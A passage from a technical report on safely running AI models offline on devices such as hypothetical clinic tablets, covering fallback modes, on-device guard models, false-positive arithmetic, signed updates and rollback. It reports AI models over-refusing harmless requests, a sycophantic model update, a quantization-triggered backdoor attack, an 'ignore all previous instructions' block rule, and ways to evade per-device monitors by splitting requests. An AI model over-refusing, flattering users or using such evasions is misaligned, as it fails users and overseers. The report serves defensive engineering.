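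Conversely, a fault can be mistaken for a safety violation. *Fixing guardrailViolation in Foundation Models* (Azish, 2026) describes Apple devices on which the model's files had never downloaded because the system and Siri used different versions of English. The software reported the model as available, then rejected a harmless prompt as a safety violation. It failed closed, but users could easily have blamed their own wording. An app can catch some of these faults by checking at start-up that the filter can tell a harmful sample from a harmless one.

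Suppose a nurse asks one of the hypothetical clinic tablets how much medicine to give a 12-kilogram child. The tablet is not connected to the supervised service that would normally answer.

| Mode | What the nurse gets | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | A dose written by the local model | The dose is wrong and looks as confident as a right one |
| Fail closed | A message that dose answers are unavailable | The nurse guesses or delays treatment |
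| Reduced mode | The stored guideline page and a simple calculator | The page is out of date, or the nurse enters the wrong weight |

If the invented fault that confuses milligrams with micrograms affects only dose answers, failing open gives 20 wrong doses a day across the fleet. Failing closed prevents them but leaves all 10,000 daily dose questions unanswered. If nurses then guessed every dose and got more than one in 500 wrong, failing closed would do more harm than the fault. In practice many would check a book or call a colleague, but a remote clinic may have neither.

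Reduced mode is better here because the nurse can still look up a guideline and calculate a dose. The tablet finds the page by ordinary word search and shows the guideline's date. If the page gives 15 milligrams per kilogram and the child weighs 12 kilograms, ordinary code multiplies the two and shows 180 milligrams, along with the calculation. The nurse could still enter the weight in pounds, as 26, and get 390 milligrams. The calculator should also require the child's age and flag a weight that doesn't fit it.

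The operator has to write and test the reduced mode in advance. The same mode can take over when a tablet's permission to run offline expires. Failing closed is still the right choice where no safe reduced function exists, such as for a robot arm whose collision check hasn't loaded.

### Help without a connection

An offline device can still be useful in an emergency, because most of what a person needs in the first few minutes fits on a few stored pages. Clinicians should write the pages, and the model should play no part in displaying them. On the clinic tablets, the help button might open a screen like this:

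> **This tablet is offline. It has not called anyone, and nobody has seen what you typed.**
>
> Ambulance: [local number]. Use the telephone at the front desk.
>
> Clinician on call: [name and number]
>
> Poisons advice: [number and opening hours]
>
> Instructions: not breathing · heavy bleeding · overdose · thoughts of suicide
>
> This tablet can't examine a patient or tell you that it is safe to wait.
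>
> Numbers last checked: [date]

The first line matters because a person may assume a device that offers help has also alerted somebody. The screen has to show which telephone to use, since a tablet with no connection usually can't make the call.

The contacts have to be local. Apple's licence bars apps that use its location features from being designed or marketed for emergency or life-saving purposes, so an operator using iPads would do better to enter each clinic's contacts during set-up than to look them up by location. The tablet can fetch new numbers when it connects each week and should show the old ones, with their date, until then. If someone moves a tablet to another district, the contacts will be wrong until staff change them, so staff should confirm the clinic's name whenever they restart the tablet.

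### Defaults that an owner can remove

The owner of a user-installed model can remove every default described here. The owner of a product model can do so only with access to the software. On a locked clinic tablet, for example, the operator can keep the filter and permission settings behind its own password.

With a platform model, the app's maker often has more control than the device's owner. Microsoft's *Responsible AI and trustworthy innovation on Windows* (2025) says developers can adjust Phi Silica's filters and standing instructions. On PCs without a dedicated AI processor, the owner can remove the model in the system settings, so an app needs a mode that works without it.

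Owners switch off protections that interrupt them. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have bypassed its permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. These users are programmers, who may be more willing than nurses to change settings. But a maker should expect people to switch off a default that interrupts them many times a day, and should put the most important limits where settings can't change them. A toy with no microphone can't record a child, and an oven with a mechanical cut-out won't overheat even if its model mishears a number.

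## Monitoring prompts and answers on the device

Even with careful defaults, a user can type a harmful request into an offline device, and the model can write a harmful answer. A monitor is a program on the device that checks this text and can block it, warn the user or save an alert. Monitors differ in what they read and in how much memory and time they need.

| Monitor | What it reads | Main advantage | Main drawback |
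|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | The prompt or the answer | Almost no delay | Miss any wording that nobody listed |
| Small text classifier | Usually the prompt | Fast enough for an ordinary phone | May do worse on long texts and in some languages |
| Guard model | The prompt, the answer or both | Can judge an answer together with its question | Takes up memory beside the main model |
| Check during generation | The answer so far | Can stop a harmful answer early | Runs many times per answer |
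| Probe | The main model's internal activations | Needs almost no extra memory | Fits only one build |

### Rules and small classifiers

The simplest monitor is a list of text patterns to block. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) includes a log in which a rule blocked a prompt beginning "ignore all previous instructions" with a recorded delay of 0 milliseconds. Rules work well for fixed phrases like this one, but a rule that blocks the word "overdose" also blocks a question from a nurse who is treating one, and it misses a harmful request that avoids the word.

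A classifier learns from labelled examples instead. Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) designed one for phones, LiteLMGuard, to defend against what they call an Open Knowledge Attack. In this attack, someone alters an open model so that it loses its safeguards when quantized, then republishes it. A person downloads the model without knowing this, notices that it answers almost anything, and gradually starts asking for harmful information in plain words. LiteLMGuard is meant to work independently of the model, since the model may be compromised.

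However, the person asking the harmful questions in this scenario also owns the phone and could switch to an app without the classifier. LiteLMGuard is therefore better suited to a locked clinic tablet than to the phones it was designed for.

To train it, Nakka and colleagues had GPT-4o write 2,440 prompts covering 61 kinds of harm. A model should answer half of them and decline the other half. They trained seven classifiers, and the best, with 15 million parameters, classified 97.75% of the test prompts correctly. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it wrongly flagged, was 2.92%. That figure is consistent with 7 mistakes on 240 harmless prompts, so the true rate could easily be half or double that. GPT-4o also wrote the harmless prompts, and they may not resemble what nurses type.

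The researchers then ran LiteLMGuard on phones to screen prompts before they reached seven small language models. They used 170 harmful prompts, both as direct requests and inside two kinds of jailbreak. Without the classifier, three of the models answered more than 80% of the direct requests. The classifier cut unsafe answers by at least 87% on average. It classified 94% of the prompts correctly, but every prompt in this test was harmful, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

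LiteLMGuard checks only the prompt, so it can't catch the error if a nurse asks an ordinary question about a dose and the model answers with the wrong dose.

### Guard models since Llama Guard

A guard model can check the answer as well as the prompt. Meta's original Llama Guard, from 2023, had about 7 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model on the clinic tablets. In 2024 Meta published a version with 1 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each, which is much more practical for a phone.

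Newer guards of about that size are more accurate than Meta's larger ones. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared them by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful items a guard catches with the share of its flags that are right. On harmful requests, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 69. Qwen3Guard-Gen, a 2025 model with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 74 or 81, depending on how the researchers converted its labels. Their own 1-billion-parameter guard scored 79.

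Many guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which takes a long time on a small device. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested whether this helps by training the same 1-billion-parameter model with and without reasoning. Both versions scored about 81.4. A 395-million-parameter classifier without reasoning scored 82.9, using about a hundredth of the computing. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a similar result for checking answers, where a 2-billion-parameter guard without reasoning slightly outscored a 3-billion-parameter guard with it.

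Compact guards still have weaknesses that matter in a clinic. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes small classifiers that nearly match a 7-billion-parameter guard on prompts but fall further behind on answers and on text in several languages. Na's classifier, in its standard set-up, can process at most 512 tokens at a time, which is too few for many patient notes. The app would have to split a long note, and the classifier could miss harm that is clear only when the note is read as a whole.

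### Checks during generation and probes

A guard that waits for the complete answer either delays it or lets the user read harmful text first. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks an answer one sentence at a time. The app holds back each new sentence until the guard has approved it, while the main model writes the next one. Across five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences. Repeated checks also give the guard more chances to make a mistake, and it wrongly flagged an average of 7.4% of safe answers, and 15% on one set.

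This method adds little delay if the guard is faster than the model. Yu and colleagues estimate that an average answer has 16 chunks of about 10 tokens, and that each check takes 36 milliseconds. At 20 tokens a second, the model needs 500 milliseconds to write a chunk, so only the final check adds delay. If the model waited for every check, the delay would be 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. But SentGuard has 4 billion parameters, more than the clinic tablet's main model, and on a tablet the two would probably have to share the same chips, so the real delay could be much longer.

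A probe avoids the second model. As the main model processes text, it produces thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

The *h* values are the activations, and the *w* values and *b* come from training on labelled examples. If the score passes a threshold, the device treats the text as harmful. A basic probe needs only a few thousand stored numbers.

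Na used a probe to study a guard model that reasons before giving its verdict. The probe's confidence that a text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end, so the guard had effectively decided before it wrote its reasons. This suggests that a probe can give a verdict early. However, Na tested the probe inside a model trained to detect harm, and an ordinary chat model may be harder to probe.

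A probe also has to match the model build, because activations differ between models and quantization can shift them within the same model. An app that receives only text from a platform model can't use a probe. If someone has sabotaged the main model, a probe still relies on that model's activations, whereas a separate guard doesn't.

LoRA-Guard (2024) is a compromise between a probe and a full guard. It reuses the main model's knowledge and adds a small set of weights for moderation. According to *Defensive M2S* (2026), it needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer extra parameters than a separate guard.

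### Memory, delay and battery

A small classifier adds a barely noticeable delay. Nakka and colleagues timed one, LiteLMGuard, on a OnePlus 12, a Pixel 8 and a Samsung S21, and it took about 135 milliseconds per prompt on average. The slowest prompts, on the Pixel, took nearly half a second. LiteLMGuard's 15 million parameters would take up 60 MB at 32 bits each.

A guard model takes much longer. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) built one for AI agents that operate a phone by tapping through its apps. Before each tap, the guard analyzes the screen to determine whether the user authorized the action. They ran a 4-bit version with 2 billion parameters on a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a chip for high-end phones. A typical check took 4.7 seconds, so a task with ten actions would take 47 seconds longer. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, running in the cloud, took 5.1 seconds for the same check and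 was much more accurate.

The phone guard used about 3.9 GB of memory, although its weights should need only 1.1 GB at 4.5 bits each. An 8-bit copy used 4.1 GB, so roughly halving the precision saved little memory. A different guard with 1.6 billion parameters used 1.2 GB but took 5.6 seconds. A maker should therefore measure a guard's memory use on the device, since the size of the weights can be a poor predictor of it. On the clinic tablets, any guard also has to fit in memory alongside the main model, which takes up 1.7 GB.

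These guards process images and generate short reasons, so a guard that processes text and returns only a verdict should be faster. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) explains that such a guard spends nearly all its time processing the input, because its verdict is a single token. The device can save time by storing the calculations for the guard's fixed instructions and reusing them for every prompt, though a long patient note will still take longer to check than a short question.

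Battery use is harder to estimate because Nakka and colleagues don't report it for LiteLMGuard. *Mobile AI Factory* (2026) sets an energy limit of 10.1 joules for a model that checks text messages for spam on a phone. If that limit applies to each message, 40 checks a day at the limit would use about 400 joules, less than 1% of the 108,000 joules in a 30-watt-hour tablet battery. An operator can measure the guard's actual battery use by running a day's prompts with it on and then with it off.

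If no guard model fits on the device, the maker can train some of a guard's effect into the main model. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) does this with a soft prompt, a short set of learned numbers that the model processes along with the user's words. The soft prompt adds less than 1% to memory use. It makes the model behave more safely but doesn't produce a separate verdict that the device could save or count.

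### Combining several checks

A device with several monitors also needs rules for how they work together. SAFESHIELD divides the work into four decisions. Suppose a nurse asks a clinic tablet how to treat a burn:

1. Admission decides whether to accept the question. Rules and a small classifier look for harmful requests and attempts to manipulate the model.
2. Routing decides what kind of question it is and which instructions the model should follow.
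3. Evidence decides whether the stored guidelines contain a relevant passage. If so, the model receives it along with the question.
4. Release decides whether the nurse sees the answer. One of its checks compares the answer with the passage from the evidence stage.

Zhou and colleagues ran this system with a 4-billion-parameter model and tested it with the links between its decisions cut. In one test, the system still made admission decisions but did not act on them, and the share of harmful requests it stopped fell from 81.5% to 54.0%. A guard that only records its decisions may help gather evidence, but it leaves most of the protection to the model and any later checks.

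In another test, on 200 questions, the release check ran without the passage the model had used. Its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, mostly because it blocked more good answers. It blocked 34.0% of all answers, up from 5.5%. The answers it released were about as faithful to the passages as before. On a clinic tablet, a fault like this would mostly show up as missing answers, and nurses might stop using the tablet.

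One of the release checks would take a lot of computation on a tablet. It has the model answer the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign that the answer is made up. In tests with five samples, it ranked a false answer as more suspicious than a correct one about 72% of the time. That is better than chance (50%), but hardly good enough to justify generating five more answers to every question.

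SAFESHIELD handled 83% of 600 varied test cases correctly. It did worst on harmful answers, where it got 70% right.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

SAFESHIELD treats every request separately and keeps nothing from one to the next, although Zhou and colleagues rewrote some of their test cases as longer conversations. It could therefore miss a user who splits a harmful request into several innocent-looking questions. It might also miss safeguards weakening over time, as they did in the two toys, if each remark seemed acceptable by itself.

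Zhang and colleagues tested a guard that keeps a short record of what the user has authorized and which instructions came from elsewhere, such as an advertisement on the screen. Removing the record lowered the share of violations the guard stopped from 83% to 73% and raised the share of harmless tasks it interrupted from about 21% to 32%. The researchers also tested the guard on 35 pairs of identical actions, where the user had authorized only one action in each pair. The guard classified both actions correctly in 22 pairs with the record and in 7 without it.

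A clinic tablet could keep a similar record for each patient's session. *Defensive M2S* instead trains guards on compressed versions of whole conversations. Either way, a tester should include long conversations, because a guard that does well on single prompts may still fail on them.

### Why most flags are wrong

Because harmful prompts are rare, a guard can classify nearly every prompt correctly even when most of the prompts it flags are harmless. The hypothetical clinic fleet answers 200,000 prompts a day. Suppose 200 of them (0.1%) are harmful, and the guard catches 90% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

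| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 3,996 | 4,176 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 195,804 | 195,824 |
| Total | 200 | 199,800 | 200,000 |

The guard misses 20 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 3,996 harmless ones. Only 180 of its 4,176 flags are right, which is about 4%. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of prompts that are harmful, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate. If 1% of the prompts were harmful instead of 0.1%, the same guard would be right about 31% of its flags. A guard that looks good on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts can therefore disappoint in a clinic.

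The next table applies published rates for real guards to the same invented fleet. The rates come from different test sets, so the table can't show which guard is best.

| Guard | Detection rate | False positive rate | Caught per day | Wrongly flagged per day | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLMGuard | 98.4% | 2.9% | 197 | 5,834 | 3.3% |
| Na's classifier, strict setting | 44.8% | 1% | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
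| Reasoning guard tested by Na, strict setting | 10.1% | 1% | 20 | 1,998 | 1.0% |
| SAFESHIELD's combined safety checks | 88.0% | 10.5% | 176 | 20,979 | 0.8% |

Na's results show the trade-off in making a guard more selective about what it flags. At a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier raises half as many false alarms as the hypothetical guard, but it also catches half as many harmful prompts. For a guard to still catch 180 harmful prompts and have half its flags be correct, its false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%, or one harmless prompt in 1,100.

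A second check can help more. The tablet could run a fast classifier on every prompt and a slower guard only on the prompts the classifier flags. If the guard also had 90% detection and a 2% false positive rate, and its mistakes were independent of the classifier's, it would confirm 162 harmful prompts and only about 80 harmless ones a day. Two-thirds of the flags would be right, although the tablets would miss 38 harmful prompts a day instead of 20. In practice the classifier and the guard would often make mistakes on the same prompts, so the improvement would be smaller. The extra delay would hardly matter, because each tablet would run the slow check less than once a day.

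### Blocking, warning and human review

If the hypothetical guard blocks everything it flags, each tablet will block a harmless prompt on most days and a harmful one about once a month. The two per cent error rate is worse than it may sound, because the mistakes will probably cluster on the clinical subjects that filters screen for, some of which are urgent. Blocking makes more sense where the nurse has another way to get help, such as a stored guideline page.

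Developers have complained of strange false positives from Apple's guardrails. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, the maker of an app about snooker, a sport in which Judd Trump is a professional player, reports that a test version of Apple's software blocked the request "Tell me about Judd Trump". A more permissive setting fixed the problem for ordinary text but not for guided generation, which makes output follow a set structure. An app maker may therefore have to choose between structured output and a looser filter. Like the earlier complaints, this one is an anecdote, and it concerns unfinished software.

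A warning leaves the decision to the nurse, so a false positive does less harm. But the nurse would see about 22 false warnings for every correct one, and would probably learn to dismiss them, much as Anthropic's testers got used to approving commands. A warning is more useful when it includes something the nurse can check, such as "This dose is higher than the guideline's maximum".

Reviewing all 4,176 daily flags by hand, at one minute each, would take about 70 hours, or almost nine full-time reviewers. They would never see the 20 prompts that the guard missed. They would also have to read patients' details, and keeping those private was one reason for running the model locally. Reviewing a random 100 flags a day would take less than two hours and turn up about four harmful prompts. The operator couldn't respond to every case this way, but would learn what kinds of harmless prompts the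 guard wrongly flags.

The operator can also set a different threshold for each action the tablet can take. If a message might be about suicide, the tablet could show a help screen even when the guard's score is fairly low, because an unnecessary help screen does little harm. It could require a much higher score before refusing to answer.

### What one device can't detect

A guard on a tablet can only check what happens on that tablet. Suppose the app switches to its built-in buttons after three blocked prompts in a row. Someone could make two attempts on each of ten tablets, 20 in total, without reaching the limit, because no tablet has a record of the attempts on the others.

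Organized campaigns like "Trolling Stone" are even harder to detect, because a guard on each person's laptop would see only that person's part.

A single device also can't be used to detect whether its activity is unusual for the fleet, because it has only its own history. If a tablet in the invented fleet flags 20 prompts in a week, the operator could compare that with the fleet average of about six and might suspect misuse. The comparison could mislead, though, because staff at a clinic that treats addiction might ask many harmless questions about drugs. To compare devices, the operator has to collect some data from them, such as daily counts of flags.

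### Who can act on a local alert

When an alert never leaves the device, neither the maker nor an emergency service can respond to it, so any response has to come from the device's own software, the user, or someone else with access to the device.

The software can immediately block the answer, show a guideline page or refuse to run a tool. But it can't find out what the user meant, or check on someone who may be in danger.

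Alerting the user works when the user wants to avoid the harm. A nurse who learns that a summary may have changed a dose can check the original note. An alert does little to stop a user who intends harm, and may help that person work out which wordings the guard misses. Small children may not understand an alert, so a toy should stop the conversation by itself and let a parent see that it did.

Someone on site can sometimes review alerts without any text leaving the building. With the hypothetical clinic's tablets, a senior nurse with a passcode would read about six flags per tablet each week, which is manageable. But only about one flag a month would be correct, so the clinic should tell its reviewers this before anyone accuses a colleague. It also has to decide who reviews the senior nurse's own prompts.

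Review by someone at home is harder to make safe. A parent who sees that a teenager has asked about suicide may be able to help. But if the teenager asked about abuse by that parent, the alert could put the teenager in danger. A maker can reduce this risk by showing the teenager a helpline first and saying clearly, before the first conversation, which alerts a parent can see.

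## Updating, reversing and withdrawing models

An operator that learns of a fault in its model usually has to send every device a new build. Devices install it at different times, some never do, and the new build may have faults of its own. A careful operator therefore lists every component of a build, signs and tests the build, and releases it in stages. The operator also watches for regressions (things that used to work and no longer do), keeps a known good version, and withdraws bad builds.

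### Listing the components

A product's behaviour depends on more than the build itself. On the hypothetical clinic tablets, a wrong answer could come from the model, the guard or an old guideline page, so the operator needs a record like this for every tablet:

| Component | Invented version | What a change could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and quantization | Clinic model 3.1, Q4_K_M | Almost any answer, including refusals |
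| Runtime | 8.2 | Security, speed, the wording of answers |
| Prompt template and settings | 14 | Tone, length, what the model declines |
| Guard model and threshold | 2.0, flags above 0.80 | Which prompts the tablet blocks |
| Guideline pages | September 2026 | Doses that nurses look up |
| App and operating system | 5.4 and 16 | Permissions, tools, storage |

Platform models are harder to list because the same name can cover several versions. Microsoft's published history of its Windows AI components lists two versions of Phi Silica for 26 June 2025 alone. Microsoft's *KB5064649* (2025) describes a later version only for PCs with Intel processors.

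Chrome also has a copy of Gemini Nano that websites can use. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), the browser measures the speed of the computer's graphics chip to decide whether to download a larger or smaller version, such as one with 4 billion or 2 billion parameters. A website's code can't detect which version it is using, so a developer investigating a complaint may have to ask the user to look it up on one of Chrome's internal pages.

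### Signing the files

A device should install only files that its operator released, which it can check using digital signatures. The operator keeps a secret key, and every device has the matching public key. Before a release, the operator's software computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. It lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with the secret key. The device checks the signature with the public key, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest, and rejects the release if either check fails.

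OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, published a standard for signing models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that one signature covers the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If it covered only the weights, someone could still change the model's behaviour by replacing a configuration file. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF has worked with Google's model-sharing site Kaggle.

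According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a quantized copy of a model needs its own signature. The signature on the original weights therefore doesn't cover a 4-bit copy that a clinic operator makes. The guide also recommends checking the signature just before loading the model into memory, because someone could alter the file after the download. It lists edge deployment among the areas that still need work.

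A valid signature shows who released a build and that nobody has changed it since, but a build that confuses milligrams with micrograms can still have a valid signature. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that producers also sign claims about a model, such as its score on a test. The clinic operator could attach its refusal results to the build this way. A signed claim can still be false, but the signature would show who made it.

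An owner who controls the device's software can remove the signature check. To verify which build a tablet is running, the operator needs attestation, a statement signed by the tablet's hardware.

### Attacks that use genuine files

An attacker can do harm without forging anything. The Update Framework's *Security*, part of the guide to a widely used design for software updates, describes several attacks that can use genuine files:

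- In a rollback attack, the attacker sends an old version that has a known weakness.
- In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps presenting files the device already has, so that it never learns of a new version.
- In a mix-and-match attack, the device gets files that were never released together, such as new weights with an old template.

Version numbers prevent an attacker from reinstalling old files, because the device can reject anything older than what it has already received. Expiry dates limit attacks that withhold updates. Each signed list of current files is valid for a limited time, so an expired list indicates that a tablet may be missing an update, even if it can't get one. A signed list of which versions belong together prevents an attacker from combining mismatched files.

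Uptane adapts this design for vehicles and divides the work between two servers. The first stores all approved software, which people sign with keys kept offline. The second automatically selects what each vehicle should install. The vehicle's main computer checks that the two agree, so an intruder who takes over the automatic server can't install their own software. The intruder could still choose an old approved version, unless the vehicle can reject it.

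Anyone who steals an operator's only signing key can send any model to the whole fleet. Uptane therefore recommends requiring several keys to sign the most important file, which lists the keys that devices should trust. If there are eight administrators, at least five should have to sign it. A small clinic operator might require two out of three.

### Blocking old versions without losing the way back

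Protection against installing old versions makes a faulty update harder to reverse. By default, Uptane gives each piece of software a release counter and rejects anything with a lower counter than the installed version, so an operator that has shipped a faulty build can't simply send the previous one again.

Uptane recommends raising the counter whenever a device must not go back to an earlier version. It advises against leaving the counter unchanged for every release, because any version could then replace any other, and an intruder could reinstall one with a known security flaw. Once the counter has been raised, staff can reinstate an older version only by fetching the offline keys and signing it again with a higher counter. This takes longer in an emergency, but an intruder on the automatic server can't do it.

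Keeping the weights and runtime separate can let an operator reverse one without the other. Suppose build 7 on the clinic tablets has a security flaw in its runtime. Build 8 fixes the flaw, but its new weights make the model refuse questions about burns. Going back to build 7 would bring back the flaw. The operator can instead make build 9 from the old weights and the new runtime, with a higher counter than either earlier build. Build 9 is a new combination and needs its own test, so it would be sensible to prepare and test it before build 8 ships.

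Apple uses a different method for urgent security fixes to Safari and some system libraries. Apple's *Background Security Improvements support* describes small patches that a user can remove if they cause trouble, and Notebookcheck reports that Apple can also remove the latest one remotely. Removing a patch returns the device to its last full software version and discards every patch installed since then, including those that worked, so organizations can forbid removal on devices they manage.

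A tablet that is offline when its new build fails needs to be able to restore the previous build by itself. It could keep that build in storage, which takes another 1.7 GB, and run a few dozen fixed prompts after each update. If the new build crashes or refuses too many of the prompts, the tablet returns to the old one. Android keeps an old model for three days, which would be too short for a tablet that connects about once a week, because the operator might discover a fault but be unable to reach the tablet before the old model is deleted. The operator must also be able to mark an old build as unsafe, or the tablet could return to one with a security flaw.

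### A rollback in a day and a rollback over weeks

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how quickly a cloud provider can restore an earlier model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night, which reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours, and ChatGPT users didn't have to install anything.

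The operator of a fleet has to wait for each device to connect. Suppose 150 of the 5,000 hypothetical tablets never connect again, and the other 4,850 wait an average of seven days. If the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, a tablet has the same chance of connecting in the next day (about 13%) however long it has been offline. The number of these tablets still without a fix after *t* days is:

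4,850 × e^(−*t* ÷ 7)

| Days after the operator publishes the fix | Tablets that will get it but haven't yet | All tablets without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,204 | 4,354 |
| 7 | 1,784 | 1,934 |
| 14 | 656 | 806 |
| 21 | 241 | 391 |
| 42 | 12 | 162 |

After 24 hours, when OpenAI's rollback was complete, 87% of the tablets would still have the bad build. The 4,850 tablets would answer about 1.36 million more prompts with it before they all had the fix (4,850 × 7 × 40). This is nearly double the earlier estimate of 700,000, which assumed that every tablet connects exactly once a week. When connections are irregular, some tablets go much longer than a week without the fix, and these answer a large share of the prompts. At one dosage mistake in 10,000 prompts, the delay would lead to about 136 more mistakes.

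The operator can't tell whether the other 150 tablets are still in use, broken or in a drawer. If staff still use them, together they answer 6,000 prompts a day with the bad build. After about seven and a half months, they would have answered more prompts with it than all the other tablets combined.

The operator would probably also take longer than OpenAI to notice the fault. OpenAI spent the weekend watching early usage and user feedback, and an offline fleet sends back little of either.

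### Releasing in stages

A bad update can do more damage than the fault it was meant to fix. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the update was live for 78 minutes and that more than eight million devices crashed. Computers that came online after the company reversed the update were unaffected, according to CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts*. An operator could make the same mistake when updating an AI model.

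If the operator of the clinic fleet withdrew a bad build after 78 minutes, only about 37 tablets would have connected and received it. Infrequent connections limit how many tablets receive a bad update, but they also delay good updates, so those tablets would wait a week, on average, for a correction.

CrowdStrike has since added more release stages, with checks along the way, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). Uptane recommends trying new software on reserved vehicles before sending it to customers. The clinic operator might start with a few tablets in its own office, then send the build to 50 clinic tablets, then 500, then the rest. It should pick the 50 at random, because the first 50 to connect would mostly be in clinics with good internet, whose patients and languages may also differ from the rest.

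A small first stage can reveal common faults but will probably miss rare ones. Suppose 50 tablets together answer 2,000 prompts a day. If the new build refuses an additional 5% of them, nurses will notice the 100 extra refusals a day. The invented dosage fault would occur only once every five days on average. The tablets would have to answer about 30,000 prompts, which would take 15 days, to have a 95% chance of producing it at least once, and someone would still have to recognize the mistake.

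OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. Automated tests of its behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. Some of the expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to block releases over such concerns, even when the measurements look good. An operator can adopt the same rule by letting a clinician stop a release without statistical evidence.

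Releasing a fix in stages also delays it when it is urgent. It would take about five days for half of the 50 tablets to connect and install the build, and the operator would learn how it was working only when they connected again. If the first stage lasted two weeks, the rest of the fleet would give about 280 more wrong dose answers. The operator can reduce this harm by first sending every tablet a small change that turns off dose answers and shows the stored guideline instead, then releasing the repaired model in stages. OpenAI did something similar when it changed GPT-4o's instructions on Sunday and replaced the model afterwards.

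The small change is also more likely to reach the device. At 2 megabits a second, a settings file downloads in a moment, while a 1.7 GB model takes almost two hours. Sending only the differences between two models may not help much. When Google updates Chrome's copy of Gemini Nano, it sends the whole model again, because the weights can differ a lot between versions. Chrome can resume an interrupted download, and a clinic tablet should be able to do the same.

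### Permission that expires

An operator can limit how long an unreachable tablet keeps using a bad build by giving each tablet permission to run the model for only a fixed time. At every connection, the tablet receives a signed statement that names its build and gives an end date. If the tablet hasn't connected again by that date, the model stops running. This extends to the model a principle that The Update Framework applies to update files: "Trust should expire if it is not renewed".

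How long the permission should last depends on how many tablets would lose the model just because their clinic has a poor connection. The table uses the same assumptions as before. Its last column also assumes that all 150 lost tablets renewed their permission just before they disappeared and that staff kept using them.

| Length of permission | Working tablets without the model at any moment | Prompts a lost tablet can still answer | Wrong doses from all 150 lost tablets, at most |
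|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 656 | 560 | 8 |
| 30 days | 67 | 1,200 | 18 |
| 60 days | 1 | 2,400 | 36 |
| 90 days | Almost none | 3,600 | 54 |

A 14-day permission would prevent a few wrong doses by taking the model away from hundreds of working clinics. A 60-day permission looks much better on these figures. But the exponential assumption treats every tablet's connection as independent, and real connections often fail together. A flood could cut off a whole district for two months, and all its tablets would lose the model in the same week, possibly when the clinics needed it most.

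Disabling a device can itself hurt people. The CrowdStrike outage affected about 8.5 million devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, and hospitals were among the organizations it disrupted. Uptane says that a vehicle's computer should still be able to start with valid software when its update information has expired. A clinic tablet whose permission has expired should switch to its reduced mode, so that nurses still have the guidelines and emergency numbers. The tablet should also warn staff a week before the permission expires, and the operator could offer a code by telephone that extends it once. The time limit can vary by function, for example 30 days for a risky one and 90 days for note summaries.

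Expiry also depends on the device's clock. If a flat battery resets a tablet's clock to a date years ago, or the owner sets it back on purpose, an expired permission will look valid. If the clock is too far ahead, the permission ends early, and Uptane warns that the device may also reject genuine updates as expired.

The tablet can store the latest date it has received from a trusted server and reject any earlier date. The stored date doesn't show how much time has passed since then, so the operator could also limit the number of prompts, which needs no clock. A limit of 1,200 prompts would last 30 days at 40 prompts a day, but a busier clinic would reach it sooner. Uptane advises against using GPS as a trusted clock because attackers commonly fake its signals.

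### When the platform's maker changes the model

A developer whose app uses a platform model doesn't choose when the model changes and can't restore the old one. When Apple released a new model with its 26.4 operating systems, it told developers to retest their prompts and, if necessary, maintain separate prompts for each model version. Developers may have to support several model versions at once, because some users install a new operating system on the first day and others wait for months.

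A model update can break an app. In *Foundation Models*, on Apple's developer forum, the developer of a health app reports having used Apple's model since early 2026 to summarize people's own glucose readings and menstrual cycles. After the developer installed the second test version of iOS 27, the model refused every prompt, even though the device, code and prompts had not changed. Two separate features failed, and Apple's more permissive filter setting made no difference. The developer concluded that the model itself had become more sensitive to medical terms.

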